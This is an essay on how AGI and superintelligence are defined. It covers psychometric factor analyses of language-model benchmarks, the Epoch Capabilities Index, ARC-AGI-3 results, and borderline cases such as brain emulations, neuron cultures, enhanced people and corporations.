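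People who admire mathematical brilliance and people who admire tact will rank the intelligence of the same two colleagues differently, even if they agree about everything both of them can do. Claims that AGI has arrived can also depend on what people value. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors concluded that "by reasonable standards" some current AI systems are generally intelligent, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. Someone could accept all their evidence and disagree about which standards are reasonable. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the field more broadly, arguing that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical ones and that more people should take part in those choices.

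Other critics point to the role of marketing. The linguist Emily Bender has called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. The computer scientist Ben Recht expresses a similar view of "AGI" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, saying that the public has to sort through a mixture of marketing hype, science fiction and actual science.

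A word can help sell things and still have a clear meaning. Farmers put "organic" on egg boxes partly because it sells eggs, but an inspector can check the eggs against a list of rules. Commercial interest is a reason to ask a company which definition it is using and to check the claim independently, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or meaningless.

Gallie's account also fits "superintelligence" less well than "intelligence". He thought that the users of a contested concept all look back to an original example whose merits they accept. Humans are that example for intelligence, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the word entered the debate through explicit definitions. Those definitions are still open to some of the same dispute, mainly because phrases like "domains of interest" require a judgement about what is worth doing.

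In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six common obstacles to setting good research goals. They recommend pursuing many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. This recommendation doesn't depend on "AGI" being meaningless, since a precise goal can also be a bad one. If the field wants one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is admirable but no easier to define, because people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings as about what counts as AGI.

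### True statements with vague words

A statement can be true even if it uses a vague word. A twelve-year-old is young, for example, although youth has no precise end. Some philosophers explain this by considering all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. On their view, a statement is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

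By this standard, it is true that a pocket calculator is not a superintelligence and that a system that far outperforms the best person at every cognitive task is one. The system that beats the best person in 17 of 20 domains may be a borderline case, because some acceptable definitions count it as a superintelligence and others don't. Scientists often work with words like this. Mitchell compares the study of AI to astrobiology, whose researchers make predictions about life on other planets without an agreed definition of life.

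We can test an argument with the same method by fixing one precise meaning, using it in every premise, and checking whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows. Vagueness does not undermine an argument that passes this test on every acceptable meaning. Müller and Cannon claim that the argument about existential risk fails on all of them, which is a much more serious fault than having borderline cases.

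This defence helps someone who wants to discuss clear cases, but not a forecaster or a court that has to decide a borderline one. It also doesn't address Kelly's objection when two minds have very different strengths and neither ranks higher under every reasonable weighting of them.

### Doing without the word

Some researchers prefer to replace the word "intelligence". Chalmers showed that one can argue for an explosion of ability without mentioning intelligence, and two common substitutes avoid the word in definitions. One is "transformative AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky promoted at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. It means roughly AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The other is a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Several laboratories'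 safety policies set separate thresholds for such capabilities.

The substitutes and the original word classify some systems differently.

| System | Superintelligence? | Transformative AI? | On a list of dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far better than people at everything, but its owners never use it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes energy almost free, and can do nothing else | No | Probably | Probably not |
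| Designs new pathogens, and can do nothing else | No | Not unless someone uses it | Yes |

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, so the term is useful for planning for large economic changes, but nobody can establish that a system qualifies until the change is under way. Whether a system qualifies also depends on everything that Narayanan and Kapoor place outside the system, so the same program could be transformative in a country that adopts it but not in one that bans it.

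A list of capabilities is easier to apply before a system is released, since testers can check each item separately without deciding how ability at chemistry compares with ability at programming. This avoids most of Kelly's objection. But the list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a system could stay just below every threshold while combining its abilities in a way that no single test measures. The thresholds also need definitions. A rule about giving "significant help" to someone making a weapon has to specify who is being helped, how much they already know and how much help is significant.

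## What tests of people and AI systems show about general capability

A list of separate capabilities is most useful if the capabilities are largely independent. If systems that are good at chemistry are nearly always good at programming too, a single score for both loses little information. Researchers have tested whether abilities are correlated in people and in AI systems. They can also check whether rival definitions of AGI agree about the same system. If they do, the vagueness of the term hardly matters for that system.

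### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures and in other species, including dogs, orangutans and deer.

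Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, *g*. One way to calculate it is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, which statisticians call the first principal component. If there are $K$ tests and every pair correlates at $r$, this sum accounts for the following share of the total variation (the variance):

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

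If ten tests have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the general factor explains 55% of the variance in scores. The share is never zero, because even ten unrelated tests would give 10%. At the same correlation of 0.5, five tests give 60% and forty give about 51%, so using fewer tests makes the general factor look slightly stronger.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the typical share in people at 40–60%. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts job performance, education and health, and that different sets of tests give versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95. The pattern therefore does not depend on one psychologist's choice of tests.

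But *g* doesn't show that people have a single underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from its possible cause, such as how fast a brain processes information. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Suppose each test uses 100 skills chosen at random from 200 unrelated ones. Two tests will share about 50 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. This produces a general factor as strong as the one found in people, although none of the skills is general. Abilities might also help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from a textbook. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

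*g* also does not remove the problem of comparing two minds with different strengths. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two people was better at all ten would be 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to about 18%. In the other 82% of pairs, each person is better than the other at at least one of the ten.

The general factor also describes differences between people, not how capable anyone is, so it doesn't provide the threshold that a definition of AGI or superintelligence needs. If everybody's score on every test fell by half, the correlations between tests would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists usually use "artificial general intelligence" for a level of ability, whereas psychologists find general intelligence at every level. By the psychologists' standard, a population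 of weak chatbots could show general intelligence, as long as the chatbots that did better at one task also did better at others.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can also use factor analysis on language models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Their sample was smaller than factor analyses usually require, so they repeated the analysis with a second statistical method.

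Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests. They expected to find a general factor and four narrower abilities, but found a general factor and only one narrower ability, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than in people. This may be partly because models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions and give very consistent scores. The tests were also rather alike, and none measured spatial ability.

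In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each AI model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, from which they predicted its performance on other tasks.

Most of the later analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) both used scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, and Krakauer used five well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a more varied set that included vision, computer use and advanced mathematics.

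| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor has 65.6% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component has about half of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor has 75% of total variance |
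| Kearns | Models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard | 19 | Main factor has 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component has 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component has 79.4% of total variance |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that the tests have in common, which excludes variance specific to each test. Krakauer's high figure comes from a few models and benchmarks. Zhu's 96 "models" are 89 distinct models, some of which appear several times with different settings for how long they reason.

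The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu kept only factors larger than random data would usually produce, which left one. Zhu reports that another team, using different rules, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Two of the analyses describe the variation in scores that the general factor does not explain. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that benchmark scores are effectively two-dimensional, and that the second dimension separates benchmarks by domain. In Epoch AI's data, models that score high on the second component are good at doing office and computer tasks on their own but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant.

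Zhu also asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that other benchmarks don't. This matters for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which depends on economically valuable work. Four such benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on each of the four from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically reliable with the methods that predicted best, but with another family of methods the average score predicted better.

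The models in Zhu's sample would probably rank in much the same order under an economic definition of AGI as under a cognitive one, though the threshold for AGI could still differ between the two. Zhu leaves open whether models that score well on these benchmarks would perform well in an actual job.

The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79, but even correlations this high leave many pairs of models without a clear winner. If ten abilities all correlated that strongly, one of two randomly chosen models would be better at all ten about 45% of the time, again assuming bell curves. In the other 55% of pairs, which model is more capable could depend on how much weight each ability is given.

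### Size, date and shared training

Test scores can correlate across models simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 in law and 30 in chemistry, and its rival scores 30 in law and 20 in chemistry. Their 2026 successors each score 60 points higher in both subjects. In each year, the model that is better at law is worse at chemistry, but across all four models the correlation between law and chemistry scores is about 0.95.

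The median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover models from many different years, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Kearns thinks the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected size, meaning the number of adjustable connection strengths in an AI model. When he removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then fitted a statistical model in which size influences the underlying abilities, and found two large factors instead of one dominant factor. They accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Both still correlated with size, however, and an average correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people.

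Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Removing the effect of date lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. A similar correction by Krakauer lowered his figure from 90% to 77%.

It is unclear whether to remove the effect of date. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, and comparing children of the same age removes this misleading connection. With AI models, though, date also reflects real progress, as Zhu points out. If someone invents a training method that improves every ability at once, later models will have it and earlier ones won't, so correcting for date would hide a real common cause.

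Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of those abilities. Models also share designs and learn from overlapping internet text, which could make their scores correlate even without a single underlying ability.

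Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and autonomous tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but this isn't conclusive either, since training on one speciality may also help with others. A better test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for followed the general factor. That is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

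The difference matters for arguments that extend the correlation to future systems. Chalmers's second argument for an intelligence explosion depends on other abilities rising with skill at designing AI. They should if the correlation is deep, but if it is contingent, they will rise only while somebody keeps paying to improve each of them. A system that redesigned itself without that investment might become a superb AI researcher and remain a mediocre negotiator.

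Krakauer argues that the general factor is already weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

He also reports that after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of it follows from arithmetic. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from that pupil's five marks, the remainders add up to zero, so a high one must be balanced by low ones. When the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. Better evidence of specialisation is that competition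 mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, though in a sample of only 19 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The predicted score is

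$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

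A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. This is useful because models soon score near 100% on a benchmark, and developers then stop using it. Epoch AI has since increased the number of benchmarks to 41.

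The method assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they made the assumption for simplicity. The method predicts most scores fairly well, and its errors show where models are specialised. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

The index doesn't show how many times more capable one model is than another. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions the same, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. GPT-5's capability is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the published scale, but it would be 9% higher after this change. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no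 good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that the size of the gaps between AI models also depends on the assumptions of the statistical method.

The larger problem for defining superintelligence is that Ho and colleagues' scale includes models and benchmarks but not people. A rising index shows that models are getting better at benchmarks, but it can't by itself show when they surpass people or at which tasks.

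### A common factor with an uneven profile

A strong general factor among models may seem to conflict with the common observation that AI systems are brilliant at some things and poor at others. There is no conflict, because the factor compares models with each other while the observation compares them with people. Suppose three models and a typical person take two tests:

| | Puzzle games | Law exam |
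|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 70 |
| Model C | 30 | 80 |
| Typical person | 90 | 50 |

Test scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores higher than the person on law and much lower on puzzle games. Factor analysis would also miss an ability that every model lacked, since there would be no differences to analyse. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so a factor analysis of these two models would not detect that ability.

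OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but scored low on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, the third version of Chollet's test, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires a system to adapt as it goes in an unfamiliar interactive environment.

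Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model keeps between moves. OpenAI tripled the score by using a harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses old material when it takes up too much room. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. So some of the model's apparent gap between mathematics and puzzle-solving came from the way testers ran it.

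### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that it scored 62.7% in a $26,000 run with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory.

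The right score depends on what is being classified. The standard harness treats every developer's model alike, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. A customer who buys the model together with OpenAI's memory management gets something closer to the 99.9% system. The two scores differ by 37 percentage points although the model is the same, so anyone setting a threshold of, for example, 90% would have to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its software.

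OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Both can be right, because systems can saturate a benchmark, scoring too high for it to distinguish between them, long before any of them meets a broader definition of AGI.

The results help with some definitions of AGI more than others.

| Definition or measure | What it requires | What Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores contribute |
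|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Very little |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Evidence about one kind of task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Evidence about solving unfamiliar problems, but not about most other abilities |
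| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Gaining much skill from little prior knowledge and experience | Evidence that it can learn new games, but not how much relevant training it had |

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the scores don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own economic definition. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark made from professional work, and even a high score there would not show that a system outperforms people at most jobs. Chollet's measure has no threshold, so it can't give a yes or no answer. ARC Prize counts cost as part of efficiency, so the $26,000 is relevant to how intelligent Astra is by that standard.

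An AI system can also score high on puzzles and still need help at work. For example, people had to intervene in most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's automated research intern completed successfully. A definition that requires a "highly autonomous" system has to account for this help, but one that counts solved problems can leave it out.

Newer systems are no easier to compare. In late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a general ranking based on users' blind votes, with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, but a version of it led the ranking for building websites. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 was also ahead of Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark results. It isn't surprising that the results differ,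 since votes measure what users prefer and benchmarks measure which answers are correct. But the gaps at the top are small, and a general factor can account for most of the differences among hundreds of models without determining the order of the best two.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen and his co-authors called some current systems generally intelligent, but Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing the same year, treat human-level AGI as still to come. They write that it may be possible within a decade, though it may also take longer than a few years.

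Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. They also mention a system that found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They still expect that many cognitive tasks may need people, depending on how much further the best systems improve. By their definition, an AGI has to match skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, so extraordinary results in mathematics and programming are not enough. Someone who required less breadth could accept the same achievements and agree with Chen.

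*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined this kind of disagreement using the simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against five families of definition, which differ in what they count as an achievement, and one position that rejects the question.

| Kind of definition | What counts | Is the claim certified? |
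|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Capability ontology | A system's place in a classification of capabilities | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of cognitive abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about labour |
| Deflationary | Nothing; it rejects a yes or no answer | No verdict |

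The claim is persuasive partly because "a well-educated adult" recalls Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to match such an adult in all ten abilities. Someone who hears the phrase may assume that the system has met that definition, even though the claim covers only "many cognitive tasks", which is an easier condition to satisfy.

The claim was certified under only one family of definitions, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement between the families than it seems. The claim is about performance on tasks, so it was most likely to meet a performance-based definition. A claim about replacing workers might have done better under the economic definitions. The preprint's single author also chose the definitions, sorted them into families and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that other people still need to apply the method independently. The claim is also an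 invented example, so the result doesn't refute Chen's actual argument.

The evidence is also getting old, since it comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on an earlier version of Chollet's test solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. Astra's 2026 scores were on a different version, so they aren't directly comparable with that figure, but they make a firm "no" under the skill-acquisition family harder to defend.

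According to the preprint, more evidence about capabilities won't settle the dispute by itself, because the definitions measure different things. This is right about a system that meets some definitions and fails others, but the definitions can still agree about other systems. A 1970s chess program would be AGI under none of them, and the five that determine whether a system is AGI would all include one that matched skilled adults at every task, learned new skills as efficiently as they do and could replace them at work. The definitions differ most on systems between these extremes, which include the ones now claimed to be AGI.

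## Brain emulations, living tissue, enhanced people and organisations

The systems that people now claim are AGI are all programs on digital computers, so hardly anyone disputes that they are artificial. Other intelligent systems, real and possible, fit the three criteria less neatly. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes five routes to superintelligence, including AI and whole brain emulation. *SRG 4*, part of an online reading guide to the book, covers the other three: enhancing people's biological cognition, connecting brains to computers, and organising networks of intelligent agents well. Definitions of ASI leave out some of what these routes could produce, sometimes on purpose and sometimes, apparently, because the writer was thinking only of computers.

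### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. To make one, researchers would have to scan the brain, work out how its cells connect and affect one another, and run a model of them. Bostrom's book calls this "barefaced plagiarism" from nature, because engineers could copy how the brain's small parts work without understanding how the whole brain thinks.

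Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be AI. He counts an emulation as AI because it would behave roughly as a person does, and for this argument he judges intelligence by behaviour alone. Searle and others who think a simulated brain might have no mind can therefore accept the argument and still deny that the emulation understands anything.

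Bostrom puts AI and emulation under separate headings, but his view is close to Chalmers's. His survey with Müller listed emulation among the research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of the respondents from AGI conferences chose it, and none from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. So Bostrom seems to regard an emulation as a machine intelligence but to reserve "AI" for systems that aren't copied from a brain. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls emulations biological, whatever they run on, because their organisation closely resembles that of a human brain.

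These writers could agree completely on what the program is and does and still classify it in three ways. If "artificial" refers to origin, the program is an AI, because people made it on purpose. It is an artefact even though nobody designed the mind it copies, just as a plaster cast of a face is an artefact even though the sculptor didn't design the face.

Anyone who wants to exclude emulations from AI also needs a boundary between copying a brain and designing a program. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* estimates that simulating every neuron separately would take about $10^{17}$ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, is a thousand times lower. Bostrom's paper suggests that researchers might reach that lower figure by replacing modules of 1,000 neurons with simpler code that does the same job. If engineers then replaced larger and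 larger modules, they would end up with a program mostly of their own design, but no single replacement would have turned the copy into an ordinary AI.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways a person might become such a program. Doctors could gradually replace parts of the brain, or they could scan it, load the result into a computer and then enhance it. Either method complicates a definition of AI as intelligence in something made rather than born. If the person survives the procedure, someone who was born now runs on a system that people made. The easiest solution is to apply "made" to whatever does the thinking now, which leaves open whether it is still the same person.

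An accurate emulation of an ordinary person would be at human level, and Chalmers notes that, past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But faster hardware might run it at a thousand times normal speed, so that it did a year's thinking in under nine hours. The two philosophers disagree about whether that would be superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 5*, another part of the reading guide, summarises three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The fast emulation would be a speed superintelligence. Chalmers, however, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so for him it is no more intelligent than the person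 it came from. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on whether "cognitive performance" includes the time taken. The emulation would beat the original person on any timed test, but its speed wouldn't help with a problem that she could never solve, however long she had.

### Living neurons that play Pong

Researchers have built small computing systems from living brain cells. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes one called DishBrain. The researchers grew neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simulation of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. They took some of the neurons from mouse embryos and grew others from human stem cells. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, reports about a million cells per chip.

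Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes gave a brief, regular burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers were testing a theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs less surprising. If the theory is right, neurons should change their activity to avoid misses, without a reward or punishment in the usual sense.

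Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen across 399 sessions. Both the mouse and the human cultures learned to keep the ball in play for longer. The controls did not improve. They included chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. The human cultures started out worse than the mouse cultures and finished slightly better.

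A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved only when hits brought regular stimulation and misses brought unpredictable stimulation. They didn't improve significantly when a miss brought silence, or when the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued.

This is good evidence of learning, but the level of play was low. The researchers counted anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally", and performance didn't rise significantly from one day of testing to the next. Kagan and colleagues use "sentience" in the title to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, not having feelings.

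Under some definitions, playing badly wouldn't matter much. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning, a common way of training programs to play games. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of practice, which is close to what Chollet calls intelligence. A culture could be sample-efficient and still lose to a three-line program that moves the paddle to follow the ball.

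Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, has since launched the CL1, a computer that keeps human neurons alive on a chip, so people can now buy a computer that some definitions of "artificial" would exclude.

Kagan and colleagues call their system a "synthetic biological intelligence" and suggest that a general version might arrive before AGI, so they treat the two as different things. In the origin sense of "artificial", however, a general version would itself be an AGI, because people choose the cells, build the chip and set the feedback. The neurons then form their own connections, much as a training algorithm sets the connection strengths in an artificial network. Only a definition that requires nonliving material excludes the system, and that exclusion looks accidental. Bostrom avoided the problem in 1998 by listing "cultured cortical tissue" among the things a superintelligence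 could consist of.

### Enhanced people

Bostrom deliberately chose the word "intellect" to include people as well as machines. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* says that the term usually refers to an AI, but that a person could qualify if technology raised their intelligence far enough. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance people first, for example by genetic engineering. One reason, given by a commenter on *SRG 4*, is that more intelligent people might be better at solving humanity's most dangerous problems. Another commenter notes that Bostrom doubts whether brain–computer interfaces would do much for healthy people.

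Chalmers isn't sure that an enhanced brain should count as AI. For his argument, he stipulates that it does if part of what the person thinks with is nonbiological, such as an implant, and he leaves open whether wholly biological enhancement counts. On this rule, a woman with a memory chip could be an AI, while her sister with edited genes and the same abilities might not be. The rule also covers minds extended by technology outside the skull, so a man of ordinary intelligence who relies on his phone to remember appointments might count as artificial.

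That suits Chalmers's purpose, which is to show that enhanced brains could also lead to an intelligence explosion, but it is too broad for a definition of ASI. Fitting an artificial implant does not make the patient artificial. If the implant eventually did nearly all of the thinking, the result would be more naturally described as an AI connected to a person, but there is no precise point at which the description should change. Genetic enhancement is less like manufacture, since a child with chosen genes still grows in the ordinary way.

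Enhanced people also complicate definitions that compare a system with humans. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect to be much smarter than "the best human brains". An enhanced woman with the best human brain can't meet this condition, because she can't be much smarter than herself. Her existence would also make it harder for a machine to qualify. Chalmers solves the problem by fixing the human baseline at current standards. Any definition meant to include enhanced people needs a similar clause.

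Chalmers expects biological enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because living tissue limits how fast a brain can run, and the brain's architecture may impose limits too. According to Bostrom, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. An enhanced person might far surpass everyone alive and still be far below what a machine could reach.

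### Companies and states

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Other writers think some organisations already qualify. The computer scientist Danny Hillis has argued that corporations and nation-states are superintelligences made up of people and machines, with goals of their own. The novelist Charles Stross has described corporations as slow AIs. The comparison fits the three criteria fairly well. Companies are artefacts because people create them deliberately. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone. It can also improve itself by hiring better engineers or reorganising its departments.

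*Are corporations superintelligent*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies excel only at work they can divide into human-sized pieces. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, so companies lack superhuman speed. They also lack superhuman quality, since Einstein invented general relativity and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

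This is a better reply than Bostrom's remark about conversation, because an organisation can delegate. A company can have an employee hold a conversation, or have its best player play chess. If delegation counts, a company can do most tasks about as well as its best employee, so easy tasks don't disqualify it as a superintelligence. But it does no better than that employee at tasks that can't be divided, and a superintelligence has to be much better than people at virtually everything.

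Delegation doesn't make the company itself think quickly, either. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but any extra intelligence the company contributes went into its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

By 2014 Bostrom had accepted that a collective could be a superintelligence, so he no longer relied on the claim that groups are not intellects. But a collective qualifies only if its performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". "Current" refers to the early twenty-first century, and the systems include organisations. Existing companies therefore still don't qualify, but now because they aren't capable enough.

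Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence is also harder to meet than his general definition, because it requires a comparison with existing groups. A new kind of organisation might greatly outperform every individual in virtually all domains but only narrowly beat the best existing corporations. It would then meet the general definition, if it counts as an intellect, but not the collective one.

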